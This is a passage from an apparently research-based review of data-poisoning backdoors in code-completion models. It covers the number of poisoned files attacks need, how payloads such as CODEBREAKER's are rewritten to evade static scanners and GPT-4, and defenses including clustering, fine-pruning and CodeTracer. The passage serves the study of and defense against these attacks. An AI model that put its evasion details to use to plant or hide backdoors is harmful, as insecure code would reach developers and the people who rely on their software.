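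In a code repair task with 46,680 training samples, the trigger was a condition that is never true, and the payload was a fixed faulty patch. When the researchers poisoned a random 0.25% of the samples (about 116), the attack succeeded 97.9% of the time on average. At 0.20% (about 93), the average was 57.8%, with a standard deviation of 30 points over five runs. Choosing the samples by how strongly the trigger affected a test model raised the average at 0.20% to 84.8%, so careful selection may let an attacker succeed with fewer samples.

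In another task, the model had to recognize vulnerable code, and the trigger was meant to make it miss the vulnerability. The training set had 21,854 samples, so poisoning 0.1% of them meant about 21 samples. The raw success rates are misleading because an unpoisoned model already missed 51–63% of the vulnerable programs containing the triggers. With one kind of dead-code trigger, poisoning randomly chosen samples raised the miss rate from 56.7% to only 60.6%. With a trigger that rewrote a number as an equivalent expression, five of the six methods for choosing which samples to poison produced no clear evidence of a backdoor. A trigger that renamed a function worked better, raising the miss rate from 63.4% to 89.2% with randomly chosen samples.

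### What else changes the number

A payload that is rare in clean code may require more poisoned files. Aghakhani and colleagues explained the poor results on cross-site scripting this way. But an attack can evidently succeed with a rare payload. Yan and colleagues found the same payload in only ten of about 432,000 clean files, and SIMPLE still succeeded on more than half of their prompts. Cross-site scripting also had the most competing secure examples in Aghakhani and colleagues' data, so rarity may not be the only reason it was difficult.

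Wang and colleagues varied one word in a fixed trigger and found that rarer words tended to work better, although the correlation was weak for two of the three models. Longer triggers also raised average success on CodeT5+ from 2.4% to 29.6% with five poisoned samples in 10,000.

Longer training can make an attack more or less successful. In the same study, attacks with five poisoned samples almost never worked on CodeT5 and PLBART during the first three epochs, but succeeded more often later. On CodeT5+, the fixed trigger worked more than 90% of the time after four epochs but only about 25% after ten. Wang and colleagues think the model eventually memorizes the few poisoned samples whole and stops responding to the trigger in new code. This could also explain why attack@10 for path traversal fell between epochs two and ten in Aghakhani and colleagues' experiment, where all 160 files came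 from ten base files.

Batch size, the number of examples a model processes before each update, strongly affected the attack's success. In Wang and colleagues' tests with ten poisoned samples in 10,000, the average success rate fell from over 80% at a batch size of 1 to under 5% at 32. Their dilution tests used a batch size of 1, which favored the attacker. Aghakhani and colleagues used a batch size of 96, so their 160 files and Wang and colleagues' 20 samples are not comparable measures of how much poison a model needs.

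The learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the model, can matter more than the amount of clean data. In Souly and colleagues' tests on GPT-3.5-turbo with 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

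## How well do poisoned files escape detection?

The counts so far assume that every poisoned file reaches the training set and stays there. But a developer can look for poison before training, inside the trained model, or after the model makes a bad suggestion. A detector's recall is the share of poisoned files it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of clean files it wrongly flags. With 160 poisoned files in 80,000, clean files outnumber poisoned ones by about 500 to one, so even a modest false positive rate produces far more false alarms than correct detections.

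### Scanning the training files

SIMPLE leaves its payload in plain code, where static analysis can find it. When Aghakhani and colleagues scanned for the cross-site scripting payload, an existing rule from Semgrep, a widely used scanner, flagged every SIMPLE file. Other scanners may do worse, since *Beware What You Autocomplete* reports that CodeQL missed 53% of SIMPLE files with the same payload.

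COVERT and TROJANPUZZLE put the payload in comments, which scanners normally skip, and CodeQL missed all of their files. But as Yan and colleagues point out, a developer who strips comments before training also removes the payload. If the comments stay, a text search of the whole file will still find COVERT's payload, provided the defender knows what to search for. TROJANPUZZLE is harder to find this way because its files never contain the complete payload.

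A user can also catch both attacks by scanning the model's suggestions for security flaws. Aghakhani and colleagues did not evaluate this defense because a payload doesn't have to be a security flaw. For example, a cloud company could poison a model to recommend its own libraries over a rival's, and a security scanner would not flag those suggestions.

CODEBREAKER is designed to get past scans of both the training files and the model's suggestions. Yan and colleagues tested it on 15 vulnerabilities, with 50 rewritten payloads for each. All of them got past Semgrep, Bandit and Snyk Code because the rewriting process kept only payloads that did. SonarCloud and CodeQL were a fairer test, since they played no part in the rewriting. Depending on the vulnerability, 94–100% of the payloads got past SonarCloud and 62–100% got past CodeQL, the strictest of the five scanners. On average, about 94%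 got past CodeQL. Since an attacker needs only one payload that works, even a scanner that 62% of payloads get past would do little to stop an attack.

Language models detected the payloads somewhat better than static scanners did. Yan and colleagues rewrote the payloads further to fool the language models. In ten trials per vulnerability, GPT-3.5 missed the payload eight to ten times and GPT-4 missed it four to ten times. Fooling GPT-4 took heavier rewriting. On a scale where 1 means the code's structure is unchanged, the payloads written to pass the static scanners averaged 0.60 to 0.92, and those written to fool GPT-4 scored 0.24 to 0.75.

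The researchers then tested two other models on payloads for 30 vulnerabilities, all rewritten to evade GPT-4. Llama-3 missed 96.7% of them and Gemini Advanced missed 83.3%. Both are 2024 models, and today's models are much better at reading code, so these rates are a poor guide to what a current model would miss.

GPT-4 also raised many false alarms. Yan and colleagues collected harmless snippets containing either of two common operations that also occur in some disguised payloads. GPT-4 flagged all 20 snippets with the first operation and 13 of the 20 with the second. Yan and colleagues think it is promising to ask a language model whether code looks deliberately obscured, instead of whether it is vulnerable, but they did not test this. They note that some programmers obscure their code for legitimate reasons, such as protecting copyright.

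### Looking for copies and unusual repositories

In both later studies, the 160 poisoned files were copies or variants of only 10 or 20 originals, which makes them easier to find. Both teams removed duplicates from the code they collected on GitHub before adding the poisoned files. For SIMPLE and COVERT, Aghakhani and colleagues used exact copies, so removing duplicates after adding them would have cut the 160 files to 10. TROJANPUZZLE's copies contain different random text, so a developer would need a filter for near-duplicates to catch them.

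Both teams acknowledge this weakness and suggest that an attacker could add random comment lines to make the files less alike, but neither tested this. The comments probably wouldn't help against a developer who strips them before comparing files. Yan and colleagues also suggest varying the set of files.

However, removing the copies may not stop the attack. *Beware What You Autocomplete* tested eight attacks, seven of which used 20 poisoned files each, with no copies, among 80,000 clean files. In those seven, the models produced the attacker's code for 35–89% of the target prompts. The eighth, TROJANPUZZLE, which needs several variants of each file, used 140 files and reached only 17–23%. A near-duplicate filter would therefore probably hurt TROJANPUZZLE most and could leave the other attacks with enough files to work.

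Schuster and colleagues considered whether a repository's size could reveal an attack. Their 800 insecure files came to about 180,000 lines of code, and only 1.5% of repositories are that large. But repositories above that size contained about 42% of the code in their training corpus, so a developer could hardly drop them all. An attacker could also use more than one repository.

Schuster and colleagues also tried MOSS, a tool for detecting copied code, on the attacks aimed at a single project. On average, it matched 42 lines between the project and the poisoned files, and 46 lines between the project and randomly chosen files, so it did not help identify the poisoned files. They expect that a project could find files aimed at it by searching the training data for its own distinctive text. Each project would have to run its own search.

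### Looking inside the model

Two other methods look for traces of poisoned files in the model's internal calculations. Both start by running files through the poisoned model and recording its last hidden state, the list of numbers from which it predicts the next token.

Activation clustering condenses each list to a few numbers (ten in these studies), sorts the files into two groups by similarity, and treats one group as poisoned. Spectral signatures instead find the direction v in which the lists vary most. If r_i is the list for file i and r̄ is the average over all files, the file's outlier score is

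s_i = ((r_i − r̄) · v)²

The method flags files whose score exceeds a threshold. This works only if the poison accounts for much of the variation in that direction.

Schuster and colleagues gave the defender a large advantage by supplying examples from the attacker's poisoned files. The first four rows below show their results for untargeted attacks. The last row shows Yan and colleagues' test of the CODEBREAKER version designed to evade static analysis.

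| Model and payload | Clustering: recall | Clustering: false positives | Spectral: recall | Spectral: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB | 86% | 81% | 80% | 83.2% |
| GPT-2, old SSL | 75% | 45% | 43% | 48.8% |
| Pythia, ECB | 100% | 87.5% | 39% | 54.8% |
| Pythia, old SSL | 100% | 33.6% | 98% | 20.5% |
| CodeGen, CODEBREAKER | 85% | 85% | 70% | 80% |

Across all of Schuster and colleagues' tests, including targeted attacks, activation clustering detected 73–100% of the poisoned files, with 34–88% false positives. Spectral signatures detected 39–100%, with 18–90% false positives.

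Clustering did no better than chance at detecting CODEBREAKER's poisoned files. It flagged 85% of them, but also 85% of the clean files. The test was small, with 20 poisoned and 20 clean files. It was also unusually hard, because the clean files came from the unaltered originals in the poisoning set, which differ from the poisoned versions only in the trigger and payload.

Even the best detection result for an untargeted attack would be hard to use, because most of the flagged files would be clean. On Pythia with the old SSL payload, spectral signatures had 98% recall and a 20.5% false positive rate. At those rates, in a set of 80,000 files with 160 poisoned ones, the method would flag about 157 poisoned files and 16,400 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged files would be poisoned. For half of them to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.2%.

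A developer with more code than they need could delete everything the method flags. In this example, that would remove a fifth of the clean data and leave about three poisoned files. With the clustering result for GPT-2 and old SSL, it would remove 45% of the clean data and still leave 40 poisoned files, twice as many as most of the attacks in *Beware What You Autocomplete* used.

These methods have also performed poorly in more recent tests. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) tested both methods and Semgrep on three small models that turn written descriptions into Python code. The attack left the descriptions unchanged and replaced secure code with insecure code that did the same job, so there was no added trigger to find. The two internal methods failed to separate poisoned samples from clean ones, while Semgrep missed poisoned samples and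 flagged clean ones. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, two forms of clustering tested on the cross-site scripting payload missed 55–91% of the poisoned files, depending on the attack.

*Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (2025) presents KillBadCode, a detector that trains a small model on a few clean snippets and measures how each token affects the predictability of code. It treats tokens that make code look unnatural as suspected triggers, and it doesn't require a poisoned model or known poisoned examples. KillBadCode clearly outperformed four earlier methods in 20 poisoning scenarios. It seems best suited to triggers that look out of place, and may struggle when the trigger is an ordinary coding situation.

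### Repairing a poisoned model

A developer who can't find the poisoned files can try to remove the backdoor from the model. One method, fine-pruning, first deletes the parts of the network that are least active on clean data, since a backdoor may depend on them. It then fine-tunes the model on trusted clean files to restore the lost accuracy.

Schuster and colleagues pruned 80% of the units in the last layer of their GPT-2 model. After data poisoning, this cut how often the model's top suggestion was ECB from 100% to 0%, and how often it was the old SSL version from 90.5% to 0.1%. But pruning also reduced general accuracy. The correct answer appeared among GPT-2's top five suggestions about 90.5% of the time, down from 92.6%, and Pythia's figure fell from 88.6% to 81.6%. Poisoning itself had barely changed these scores.

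Aghakhani and colleagues had less success removing the path traversal backdoor. After ten epochs of training on clean files, attack@10 was still 55% for SIMPLE, 52.5% for COVERT and 25% for TROJANPUZZLE, down 25 to 30 percentage points. Pruning 8% of the neurons instead of 4% gave similar results. The model also became slightly worse at coding.

The different measures don't explain the gap between the studies, because GPT-2's confidence in ECB also fell to 0.2%, so ten sampled suggestions would rarely have included it. Schuster and colleagues pruned much more heavily and used a single item as the payload instead of a longer piece of code, but no experiment has tested which difference mattered.

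It is also unclear how much the pruning contributed in the later study. When Aghakhani and colleagues kept fine-tuning on the poisoned data for ten epochs in the earlier run, attack@10 fell even lower than after the repair. Those epochs were eight times longer, so the comparison is rough, but extra training alone can weaken this backdoor.

Fine-pruning also depends on the clean files containing no poisoned ones. Ten poisoned files among the 10,000 were enough to keep SIMPLE's attack@10 at 80% after three epochs. COVERT's rate was also 80%, compared with 72.5% when all the files were clean, and TROJANPUZZLE's was 55%, compared with 37.5%. Longer training restored some of the benefit. After ten epochs with the ten poisoned files, the rates were 65% for SIMPLE, 67.5% for COVERT and 25% for TROJANPUZZLE, whose rate was no higher than with a completely clean set.

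Other defenses act during training or when the model writes code. DeCE changes the training objective so that the model is less likely to overfit to triggers. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) compared DeCE with activation clustering, KillBadCode and other methods on natural backdoors, which are trigger-like weaknesses that nobody planted. Most did not work consistently across tasks and models. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) proposes a defense that runs while the model generates Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, whose flaws are hard to fix after manufacture.

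### Tracing a bad suggestion back to its source

A developer who has an example of the insecure code knows much better what to look for. *Beware What You Autocomplete*, from July 2026, introduced CodeTracer, which starts from a user's report of a bad suggestion. A language model, GPT-4.1 by default, writes a structured description of the insecure behavior. CodeTracer then compares the suggested code with each function in the training files and keeps the 500 files with the closest match. The language model checks each of these files for the same insecure behavior.

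The researchers tested CodeTracer on SIMPLE, COVERT, TROJANPUZZLE, three versions of CODEBREAKER and two other attacks, each with three vulnerabilities. It missed at most 3% of the poisoned files and wrongly flagged between 25 and 72 of the 80,000 clean ones, a false positive rate below 0.1%. Most tests had only 20 poisoned files, so more than half of the flagged files were clean. A person could still read all the flagged files, because there were fewer than a hundred rather than 16,000. After the researchers removed the flagged files, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time.

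CodeTracer missed at most 2% of the poisoned files when the number of clean files grew to 8 million and the number of poisoned files stayed the same. The researchers also designed two attacks to evade it. It missed 5% of the poisoned files in the attack aimed at its search and 2% in the one aimed at the language model's judgment. Tracing one bad suggestion took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33.

In the same study, a language model used as an ordinary detector missed 62–89% of the poisoned files in the cross-site scripting case. CodeTracer seems to miss fewer largely because it has the bad suggestion to work from, so it can search for one particular behavior instead of anything suspicious.

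CodeTracer can't prevent the first bad suggestion, and someone has to recognize that suggestion as insecure and report it. The researchers simulated these reports by having the poisoned models generate 100 bad suggestions. They assumed that users report honestly, but an attacker could submit false reports to get clean files removed, so they suggest that a person check reports before the developer acts on them.

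### Will programmers notice?

Yan and colleagues tested whether programmers notice insecure suggestions. They recruited ten people with an average of 5.7 years of programming experience, six of whom had a background in security. Each completed one task using a poisoned model and another using a clean one, without knowing the study's purpose. The first task was to fetch product categories from another website and display them on a web page. The poisoned model offered two payloads, one that exposed the page to cross-site scripting and one that disabled certificate checks.

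All ten participants ended up with insecure code. Nine accepted at least one payload unchanged. The tenth, who had security experience, made small changes because of doubts about whether the code would work, but left the insecure part in place.

The study is too small to tell how often programmers in general would accept a payload. If nine out of ten people accept one, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Yan and colleagues found no significant difference between acceptance of the poisoned model's code (eight of ten, by the count they used for this test) and the clean model's (seven of ten), but with so few people, the test could have missed even a large difference. The study also couldn't show whether security experience helps, because it compared only six people with four.

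Every participant used the poisoned model for the web page and the clean model for a different task, a simple chat server, so any difference in acceptance could come from the tasks instead of the models. Participants also had less reason to check for security flaws in short lab exercises than they would in software that people depend on.
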